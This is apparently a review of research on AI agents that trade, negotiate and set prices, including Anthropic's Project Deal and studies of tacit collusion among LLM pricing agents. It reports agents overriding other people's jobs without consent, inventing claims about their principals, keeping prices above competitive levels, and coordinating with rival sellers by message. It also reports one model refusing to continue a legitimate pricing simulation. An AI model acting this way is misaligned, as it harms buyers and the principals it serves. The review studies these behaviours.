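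Suppose the bicycle's owner also has a box of plates worth $2 to her and $12 to someone across town. If each of them spends half an hour on the deal and values an hour at $15, they use $15 worth of time to gain a $10 surplus. If their agents can do the work for a few cents, they keep nearly all of the $10. Shahidi and colleagues think that deals like this, which nobody would otherwise attempt, may matter more than the time people save on deals they already make. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a platform that can cut the time farmers and food buyers need to reach a deal from days to 22 seconds.

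Shahidi and colleagues also expect problems. Messages that take little effort to send can clog a market, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Even if using an agent makes sense for each person, the group may be worse off when everyone uses one. Agents also have to learn what the people they represent want, which is harder for some tasks than for others. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the local school.

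Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that the present course leads to a vast market of AI agents that nobody designed and whose effects pass easily into the human economy, a property they call *permeability*. They worry that a failure among agents could then spread to the wider economy, and that people with better agents could pull ahead of everyone else. One remedy they discuss is to give every user's agent an equal amount of a virtual currency.

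### Sixty-nine colleagues trade their belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market the company ran for employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of the 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The market ran in Slack, where software picked agents in random order. On its turn, an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The volunteers could not step in once trading began, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold.

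In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The volunteers then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. One agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and another accepted. In the survey afterwards, 46% of respondents said they would pay for a service in which agents make deals for them.

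Many of these were the small deals that Shahidi and colleagues have in mind. The median price across the experiment was $12, and few people would spend an evening haggling over that amount. But Anthropic did not run a comparison market in which the same people traded without agents, so we cannot tell how many of the deals a notice board would have produced. The budgets also totaled $6,900, more than the value of everything the agents traded, and being given $100 may have made people more willing to buy.

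Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people, goods and instructions. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In Runs B and C, each volunteer's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only Run A led to real exchanges, but the volunteers did not know that until they had finished the survey.

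Because people were randomly assigned the stronger or weaker model, Anthropic could estimate the effect of having the stronger one. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| **Chance that a listed item sells** | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
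| **Price received for the same item** | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| **Price paid for the same item** | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average person took part in about 5.4 deals in the real run, counting both purchases and sales, so two more is a large difference. Both price effects are more than a fifth of the median price. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. An Opus agent also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several bidders pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

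The price estimates are less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals. Participants were assigned models at random, but which items sold, and to whom, was not random. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents found better opportunities, the figures may overstate their effect on price. Average prices are even harder to interpret. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated extra cost of buying through Haiku, so much of it probably reflects differences in the goods.

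The results also do not imply that everyone would gain if everyone had Opus. Some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku agents in the same market, and the buyer loses whatever a better seller's agent gains on price. These results therefore give some support to the worry about inequality in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Giving every volunteer the same $100 did not prevent this inequality, and an equal allowance of virtual currency would leave the same gap unless the agents were equally good too.

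Instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their asking prices, which were $26 higher on average. After allowing for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. They also had no significant effect on sellers' chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one volunteer asked for an exasperated cowboy, the agent played that character.

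### What the losing side noticed

People whose agents ran on Haiku did not rate their deals as less fair than Opus users did. On the survey's scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 each meant unfair to one side, deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06 and deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain this difference.

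Anthropic also asked the volunteers to rank their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. People may also have ranked the results by the items they got, such as a snowboard or a stack of books, and mostly ignored price differences of a few dollars.

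The fairness averages could also hide unfair deals. If a Haiku agent sold one item for too little and paid too much for another, the two ratings might average out to "fair", because the scale runs from unfair to the seller to unfair to the buyer. It is well established that Haiku users did worse, but less certain that they could not tell.

A gap would be even harder to notice in an ordinary market. The volunteers saw the results of all four runs before they answered the survey, but a seller outside the experiment would see only the $38 she got for her broken bicycle. She would have to learn that a similar one had just sold for $65 and then work out that the agent was the reason.

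This market differed from most in other ways too. The volunteers worked for the company that made the agents and would see their trading partners again at the office, so one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. The stakes were low, nobody made a living by selling, and every agent ran on a Claude model. A market with agents from several developers could have larger gaps, since models from different companies bargain differently.

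### What five minutes of conversation leaves out

One Project Deal volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had judged his taste very well but had no information about what he owned.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured this kind of ignorance. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get each person a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare that ranking with the agent's idea of their taste.

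The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their principals. Better bargaining does not fix this. If an agent acts on the mistaken assumption that its principal prefers crime novels to history, greater skill makes it more likely to get a crime novel. Taste probably matters more for books than for a bicycle or a box of printer paper, so the result may not apply to every purchase. It is consistent with the view of Shahidi and colleagues that it will be harder for agents to act for someone with many preferences than for someone who mainly wants a good price.

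An agent might misjudge its principal because people cannot spell out everything they want, or because it misreads what they do tell it. The 61% figure combines the two problems. A longer interview could help with the first, but it would take up some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Imas and colleagues found that instructions had a large effect among agents sharing one model. The two results are compatible, because that effect could still be smaller than the effect of moving to a much better model.

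### Markets where the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger, simulated market built by Microsoft researchers. Each invented customer and business has its own agent, and the businesses include Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It can search a catalogue, send messages, receive offers and pay. It does not know at the start which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses' agents do not know the customer's budget.

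This design lets researchers calculate *welfare*, the total benefit that customers get from their deals, and compare it with the best possible result. Leading models came close to that result only when the search tool was ideal, and performance fell sharply as the market grew. This counts against Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that an agent will compare thousands of options where a person would look at a few, at least for models from 2025.

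All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a fast response gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. In the bicycle market, a seller whose agent replied at once with a price of $65 could beat another who offered an identical bicycle for $45 a moment later. The second seller would then have more reason to reply faster than to lower the price.

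Project Deal could not have revealed this bias clearly, because its agents acted in random order and no seller could win by being quick. Random order is therefore one possible remedy. A market could also collect all offers for one minute and show them to the buyer's agent together, though the agent might then favour the one at the top of the list.

The agents in Microsoft Research's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, were also vulnerable to manipulation by businesses that wanted to sell to them. Project Deal had little of this because Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Its favourable results therefore come from the gentler of the two settings. In a talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal and his colleagues respond to the agents' failures there by calling for agents to be trained for social reasoning.

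### Sellers and platforms that learn an agent's habits

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) studies only how a shopping agent chooses between products, using a mock store called ACES. Agents running on different models chose differently, so the market share of a fitness watch or a stapler could rise or fall sharply when the model changed. When the researchers rewrote a product's listing once to appeal to the agents, its market share rose significantly in 25% of experiments. Simple instructions to the agent did not reliably remove its biases.

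A modest price cut or a better rating did not guarantee that an agent would choose a product. This can raise prices without collusion. If the buyer's agent overlooks a $5 difference, a seller who cuts the price by $5 gives up money and wins few extra sales. Each seller then does best to charge more, even in a single round with no threat of punishment. This raises the competitive benchmark, so the profit gain over that benchmark could be zero while the buyer still pays more than before.

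*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) adds the platform that runs the store. The platform decides how products appear, and the sellers write the descriptions, choose keywords and set reference prices that make an offer look cheap. Through trial and error, a seller can learn that certain wording wins more sales without knowing that it exploits a flaw in the agent, and a platform can learn the same about the order of its search results.

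Suppose an agent chooses a certain bicycle 10% of the time. Listing it first doubles that share, and so does rewriting its description. If the effects multiply, doing both raises the share to 40%, a gain of 30 percentage points, while each alone adds 10. The platform and the seller then profit from what the other does, although they have never discussed it.

People have biases too, but these vary from person to person. Copies of one shopping agent share the same biases and show them consistently, so a trick that works on one customer's agent will probably work on many. A developer could retrain the agent, but the platform and the sellers would also keep learning.

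"Collusion" is a debatable name for this. Neither side expects punishment from the other, and an investigator would find no agreement or price war.

### An agent each, or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested Shahidi and colleagues' warning that sensible individual choices can harm the group. In its 77 scenarios, people shared something scarce. In one arrangement, a single agent, the *coordinator*, received everyone's requests. In another, each person had an agent, and the agents could message each other. The scenarios involved dividing a resource more than buying and selling, but the agents faced a similar problem to those in a market, since no one could get everything they wanted.

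In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight allowance for an AI service. In another, programmers competed to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which had to move other patients to make room. The table gives the average results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

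| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI allowance** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

With the AI allowance, many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial. Trials with such interference usually scored higher, so a group could do well even when some of its members were treated badly.

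More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents reached the goal in 81% of cases when they could not message each other and 70% when they could. The agents that could not message still had shared patient notes, which may have given them the information they needed with less distraction. Better instructions raised the messaging agents' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. That comparison favours the separate agents, because the coordinator was tested without the new instructions.

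In the fourth setting, the closest to shopping, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In nearly every completed order, someone had sent the request to the agent that checked out, but that agent had seen it in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, it placed the order before the message appeared.

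Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed trials with a program that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request in 73% of trials, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the trials without the program. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, presumably because that agent could also order too soon.

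Some agents also made things up about the people they served. Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, found at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of the Opus 5 teams' trials and 53% of the Sonnet 5 teams'. The researchers did not check these judgments against human ones. In a harmless example from Project Deal, an agent said it had been slow to reply about the dog because it was busy moving house.

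The coordinator's advantage depended partly on the simulated users' honesty. They described their real deadlines and needs, and the coordinator accepted what they said. In a market, buyers and sellers have reason to misstate their reservation prices, even to a neutral go-between. Colleagues who share a computing budget have a similar reason to exaggerate, and some would probably claim that all their jobs were urgent once they learned that the coordinator put urgent jobs first.

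## Pricing experiments in which agents cannot communicate

If two sellers' agents see only each other's prices and their own sales, they cannot collude explicitly. Their prices may still be above the competitive benchmark, either through tacit collusion or because the agents misjudge demand. An experimenter can tell these causes apart by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching whether the other punishes it, but most experiments with LLMs have not included that test.

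### The standard market

Most of these experiments use a simulated market from "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020) by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round they set prices p1 and p2 at the same time. Out of 100 potential customers, the first seller gets

100 × A / (A + B + 1), where A = e^((2 − p1)/0.25) and B = e^((2 − p2)/0.25)

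The 2 stands for the quality of each product. The 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to buyers, and a smaller number would make buyers switch more readily to the cheaper seller. The 1 represents the option of buying nothing. After each round, each agent sees both prices and its own sales and profit, but never the formula.

At the competitive benchmark price of $1.47, each seller earns $22.29 a round. A monopolist who owned both products would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 on each. If both sellers charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.66, that seller earns about $41 in that round and the other about $20. If a single cut led to competitive prices forever, undercutting would be unprofitable for any seller with a discount factor above about 0.39.

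### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues had each seller use a simple learning program called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry estimates the profit from charging that price, including discounted later profits. After each round, the program updates one entry:

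new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the next row)

Here δ is the discount factor, and α sets how much weight the program gives to its latest experience. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time.

Pairs of these programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other punished it with cuts of its own, which faded over several rounds until the high price returned. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the test with programs whose profit gain had been 0.86. A 10-cent cut led the rival to cut its price by 13 cents one round later, and the first seller lost money by undercutting.

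Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel were among those who doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs need very long training. With 20 possible prices, the table has 400 rows and 8,000 entries, and the program must try each entry many times while its rival is also changing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* follows Calvano and colleagues in treating training as complete only when the preferred price in every row has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changes its prices daily would need 274 years for those rounds alone. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but the simulated customers and rivals would have to resemble the real ones. Den Boer and colleagues also showed that prices can stay high because a program stops experimenting too early to discover that undercutting is profitable.

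### Language models in the same market

The objection about training time largely does not apply to LLMs. Their developers have already trained them on text about business and economics, so an agent can reason about prices from the first round.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested pricing agents that cannot communicate in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and have added experiments since, most recently in a revision of August 2026. They first had each of five models set prices as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. It earned at least 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of the rounds after the first 100. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once explaining that its advice might take advantage of consumers.

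In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds. Each round, an agent received its cost, an upper limit for sensible prices, both sellers' prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. It then explained its reasoning, rewrote its notes and set a price. The notes mattered because an LLM retains nothing between calls. In the single-seller market, all 12 agents with notes found the monopoly price, compared with 6 of 12 without them.

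Fish and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or price wars, or tell the agents that the other seller used software. They tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first included the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

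Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to monopoly profits. The table shows average results from the last 50 rounds for the second version and for two later experiments.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive benchmark** | $1.47 | $22.29 | 0 |
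| **GPT-4, second version** | $1.689 | $28.62 | 0.55 |
| **GPT-4, second version, told to prefer earlier profit** | $1.685 | $28.25 | 0.52 |
| **GPT-5.2, first version** | $1.79 | $27.19 | 0.43 |
| **Monopoly** | $1.92 | $33.75 | 1 |

Fish and colleagues found the same result with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, two years after the main experiment, so it is not limited to early models. High prices also persisted when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other.

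The difference in wording did not work by giving the agents new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, agents with either version answered yes 20 times out of 20. A shopkeeper would struggle to predict the effect of such a sentence, and asking the model may not reveal it. GPT-4 replied to Fish and colleagues that it would not help a seller collude.

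The instruction to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference, which Fish and colleagues take as a sign that the high prices are robust. But the instruction doesn't specify how much to discount later profit. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and in theory a factor of 0.39 is enough for collusion in this market. A stronger instruction did lower prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where agents told to care only about the current round's profit charged the competitive price.

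Fish and colleagues also tested auctions in which two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, so in the competitive outcome both bid the full value and gain nothing. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits gained an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, while those told that higher bids win more often gained 0.6%. If both agents bid zero, each would gain an average of 50%, so even the first group was far from full collusion. Fish and colleagues did not test whether the bidders punished each other.

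### Whether the agents fear price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the first version of the instructions, which led to higher prices.

They then tested whether the notes affected the prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and compared its next price with the one it had originally set. The price rose by an average of 3.9 cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time. This could have affected the price, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Written concerns about price wars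 therefore do influence the agents' prices. How much of the high price they explain is less clear, since they appear in only about one sentence in 400.

An agent may fear a price war even if its rival would never start one, so Fish and colleagues tested for actual retaliation by measuring how each seller's price followed the other's. When one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower with the first version of the instructions and 0.2 cents lower with the second. They interpret this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

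Tran and Yu give good reason to doubt that interpretation. When a rival cuts its price, a seller's most profitable price falls too, even if the seller cares only about the current round. In this market, such a seller would answer a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 3 to 4 cents, depending on the starting prices. When Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, to care only about current profit, its prices still tended to move in the same direction as its rival's. Fish and colleagues showed that the agents charged supracompetitive prices, partly for fear of price wars, but their price data do not show that the agents punished each other's price cuts.

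### Forcing a price cut

In their own test, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that influence their answers. In one copy, they force an agent to cut its price by 10% for one round. They count the rival's response as punishment only if it is larger than that of a seller who maximises current profit and the cut is unprofitable.

They applied versions of this test to nine LLM pricing agents that had received instructions but no special training. Only GPT-5.2 punished. In the set-up of Fish and colleagues, it lowered its price by 1.01 times a forced cut, compared with 0.37 times for a seller who maximises current profit. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Willingness to punish is therefore not enough unless the sellers also arrive at a high price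 together.

The other agents often priced high without punishing rivals. Qwen3-8B charged more than a monopolist would. Tran and Yu also changed the unit of currency by a factor of ten. Of the seven agents that used their own instructions rather than those of Fish and colleagues, six then priced at a different level relative to the benchmark. Changing the unit should not affect sellers who respond to profits, so these agents seem to have chosen prices that looked reasonable as numbers.

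Some models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their answers but never retaliated. Sellers that wrongly expect retaliation can keep prices high for a while, but a seller that tries a price cut will find it profitable.

The test uses a price cut that lasts only one round, so it could miss an agent that ignores a single cut but punishes repeated ones. Tran and Yu also ran GPT-5.2 for fewer rounds than Fish and colleagues did, and prices were still falling when two of the eight sessions ended.

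### What the agent can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) made the market more competitive by giving both sellers identical products, so every customer buys from the cheaper one. Most standard learning programs end up pricing close to cost in this market, though those that learn only from their own profits can take between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to get there.

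One study compared two ways of using an LLM to set prices. In the first, which follows Fish and colleagues, the agent sees the full price history and sets a price each round. In the second, it sees a summary of its own results and updates its pricing only every 25 rounds, by giving a probability for each possible price. Prices stayed well above cost when both sellers used the first method, but fell close to cost when both used the second.

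In further tests in a market with differentiated products, prices depended most on the information agents saw. Prices stayed high when agents gave probabilities but still saw the full history. They changed most when agents could not see the rival's prices or saw a summary instead of the history. Each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss the effect of this information on prices.

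Hiding the rival's prices also removes the information an agent would need to punish a price cut, so the result fits tacit collusion. But prices can also rise for a simpler reason that involves no threat of punishment. In one run, an LLM agent faced a fixed rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the rule. Because they split the customers, the rule made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed.

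A more capable opponent, a learning program that could work out the profit from every possible price, exploited the LLM agent by staying a step or two below its high prices, and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds. The LLM agent gave up its high prices only after about 200 rounds, whereas an agent that reliably punished undercutting would have reacted much sooner. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

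### When the sellers differ

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same model with the same instructions and information. Real competitors are likely to differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that such differences usually weaken collusion, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) finds that the effect depends on which models are in the market.

The *Fragility* experiments vary how patient two agents are and whether each can see the other's past prices. Each agent is either patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, or myopic, with a discount factor of 0. In a further condition, both agents are patient but one is not shown its rival's past prices. The agents run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition. The researchers repeated the experiments with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. The table gives the average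 price relative to the benchmark of $1.47, followed by the profit gain that the demand formula implies if both sellers charge that average.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek, price | DeepSeek, profit gain | GPT-5-mini, price | GPT-5-mini, profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | +22% | 0.91 | +57% | 0.14 |
| **One patient, one myopic** | +10% | 0.49 | +36% | 0.96 |
| **One cannot see rival's prices** | +7% | 0.36 | +42% | 0.83 |
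| **Both myopic** | 0% | 0 | −29% | −1.75 |

With DeepSeek, both kinds of difference reduced prices and profits, as the theory of collusion predicts. The GPT-5-mini results are less clear, because that model's prices reflect mistakes as well as incentives. Two patient agents charged $2.31, far above the monopoly price of $1.92, and lost so many customers that they earned little more than under competition. Making one agent myopic lowered the price to $2.00, which was better for buyers but also much more profitable for the sellers. Two myopic agents charged barely more than cost, although each would have earned more in the same round by charging more.

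Adding sellers also made high prices harder to sustain, but less so than the study suggests. Three patient DeepSeek agents charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist would charge for three products. Four charged $1.63, and five never settled, with the lowest price ending at about $1.51. The study reports these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the benchmark, but it uses the benchmark for two sellers in every case. The competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five, so the agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive price.

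Lee's experiment varies the models while keeping the instructions and information the same. Four sellers use the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The benchmark price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

| Sellers' models | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
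| **Four Claude** | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| **Four Gemini** | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| **Four GPT** | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | $1.82 | 0.73 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | $1.56 | 0.33 |
| **One of each** | $1.41 | 0.02 |

The profit gain can be misleading. The GPT sellers had a negative gain because their prices drifted far above the monopoly level, so their customers would have been better off buying from a monopolist.

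On average, mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than markets with a single model. Opening prices help explain the differences between markets. Every Gemini agent began at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50. Prices usually fell for about 30 rounds and then levelled off. Markets with Gemini started higher and tended to settle higher. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at the opening level of $3.00. In those runs, each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

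The models that kept prices high did not gain the most. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged an average of $1.85 and DeepSeek $1.79. DeepSeek's lower price gave it a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek did better than Claude, Claude better than Gemini, and all three better than GPT. Fish and colleagues had found something similar when they paired an agent given the first version of their instructions with one given the second. The agent with the first version charged more but earned less.

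Lee recorded what happened when one seller newly undercut another, without forcing any price cuts. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents responded with a cut in the next round about half the time. After that, Gemini agents did so 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. Once high prices had settled, sellers therefore faced little punishment for undercutting. A seller could have undercut by more and kept most of the gain, but the agents rarely tried.

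The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Impatience and missing information reduce an agent's incentive or ability to sustain high prices. A different model may tend to price higher or lower, so adding it can move prices in either direction. In the *Fragility* experiments, pairing the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a smaller version also left prices almost unchanged, at 21% above the benchmark.

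Neither study estimates the size of the effects precisely. Only Lee's market with one of each model differed significantly from the single-model average after correction for multiple comparisons, and only on one of two tests. The combination of Gemini and GPT had a profit gain of 0.05 on the first day of data collection and 0.65 on the second. Both studies also used fairly small or cheap models, so the ranking of companies may not hold for their best models.

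### What further training teaches

A firm might train a model further before using it. Tran and Yu trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In most runs they used Qwen3-0.6B, which at first charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. The opponent it trained against strongly influenced what it learned.

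When it trained against copies of itself, the model learned to charge $1.50, close to the competitive price, whatever its rival did. Against an opponent that always copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high, since the opponent would match any cut a round later. A third opponent undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half the rounds, and the model learned to match each cut.

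Tran and Yu then paired the trained models with copies of themselves. Two models trained against the copying opponent both charged about $2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first run Tran and Yu describe, two models trained against the cheater did the same. But when the researchers forced one seller to cut its price by 10%, the rival in the first pair did not respond and the cut raised the seller's profit, while the rival in the second pair matched the cut in full and the seller's profit fell. No analysis of the original prices or profits could have distinguished the two pairs.

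The punishment deterred a 10% cut in only four of the nine runs with the cheater, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. The model also never learned to start a price war, although that would have stopped the cheating and earned more than matching the cuts. It tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely to learn from the reward. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned to start them in every run, though mostly in situations like those in which they had forced one. Larger models might try more strategies without being forced, but the largest that Tran and Yu trained had four billion parameters.

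Firms can also improve an agent by rewriting its instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents compete in four markets for 30 rounds each. An LLM then read the records and revised the agents' shared instructions to try to increase their total profit. After three revisions, prices were steadier and the two sellers' profits were closer to their respective monopoly levels, but their total profit had not changed significantly. The agents behaved similarly in four new markets.

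The final instructions required each agent to stay somewhat cheaper than the leading seller, avoid matching its price exactly and stop testing higher prices after weak results. Tian interprets these rules as tacit coordination, but staying cheaper than a rival is also ordinary competition. The experiment never forced an agent to cut its price, so the results don't show whether the other would have punished it. The arrangement also resembles two competitors hiring the same consultant to raise their combined profit, rather than two firms each improving their own agent.

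### Simulated traders who share a mistake

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in work published through the Wharton School, studied Q-learning programs that trade a financial asset. Tran and Yu describe this kind of market as one where a few traders privately learn what the asset is worth, while others place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and raises the price when there are more buyers. If the informed traders buy aggressively, they raise the price they pay, so they would earn more as a group by trading less. Two informed traders acting as a cartel would place orders about 25% smaller than two competing traders would, and earn 12.5% more.

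Dou and colleagues found that the programs can learn to hold back for two reasons. When there is little random trading, the programs can tell from the price whether another trader has become more aggressive, and they learn to punish it. When there is a lot of random trading, the price is too noisy for punishment to work, but the programs still hold back because they share a learning error. Profits from large orders vary the most, so a large order that does badly by chance can look like a serious mistake. The program then stops placing large orders, so it never learns that they are usually profitable.

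When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with more random trading, the programs' trading moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when the researchers forced one trader to be more aggressive, the other did not react, and the first made more money. A myopic program, which cannot take future punishment into account, held back even more than a cartel would. The restraint disappeared when the programs also calculated what their other possible orders would have earned. With little random trading, the other trader did react to forced aggression, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

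## Experiments in which agents can communicate, and attempts to prevent collusion

Pricing agents that cannot communicate often charge high prices without punishing anyone who undercuts them. If they can send messages, one seller can propose a price floor and the others can accept it. But sellers face no penalty for breaking the agreement, so it does not always raise the prices buyers pay.

### Sellers in a metals auction

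Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five seller agents and five buyer agents trade an unnamed heavy metal. In a *double auction*, sellers name asking prices, buyers name bids, and a trade happens when a bid reaches an asking price. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Sellers had instructions to "secure maximum profitability for our company" and to balance high margins against making sales.

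Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers in ten sessions, and sellers could not communicate in another ten. The instructions did not suggest using messages to raise prices. A separate model read the sellers' reasoning and rated how much they tried to coordinate, and sellers who could send messages scored significantly higher. Agrawal and colleagues then added an overseer, pressure from a chief executive, or both. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, found by dividing the sellers' total profit by the profit on an average trade.

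| | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |
| **Messages** | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
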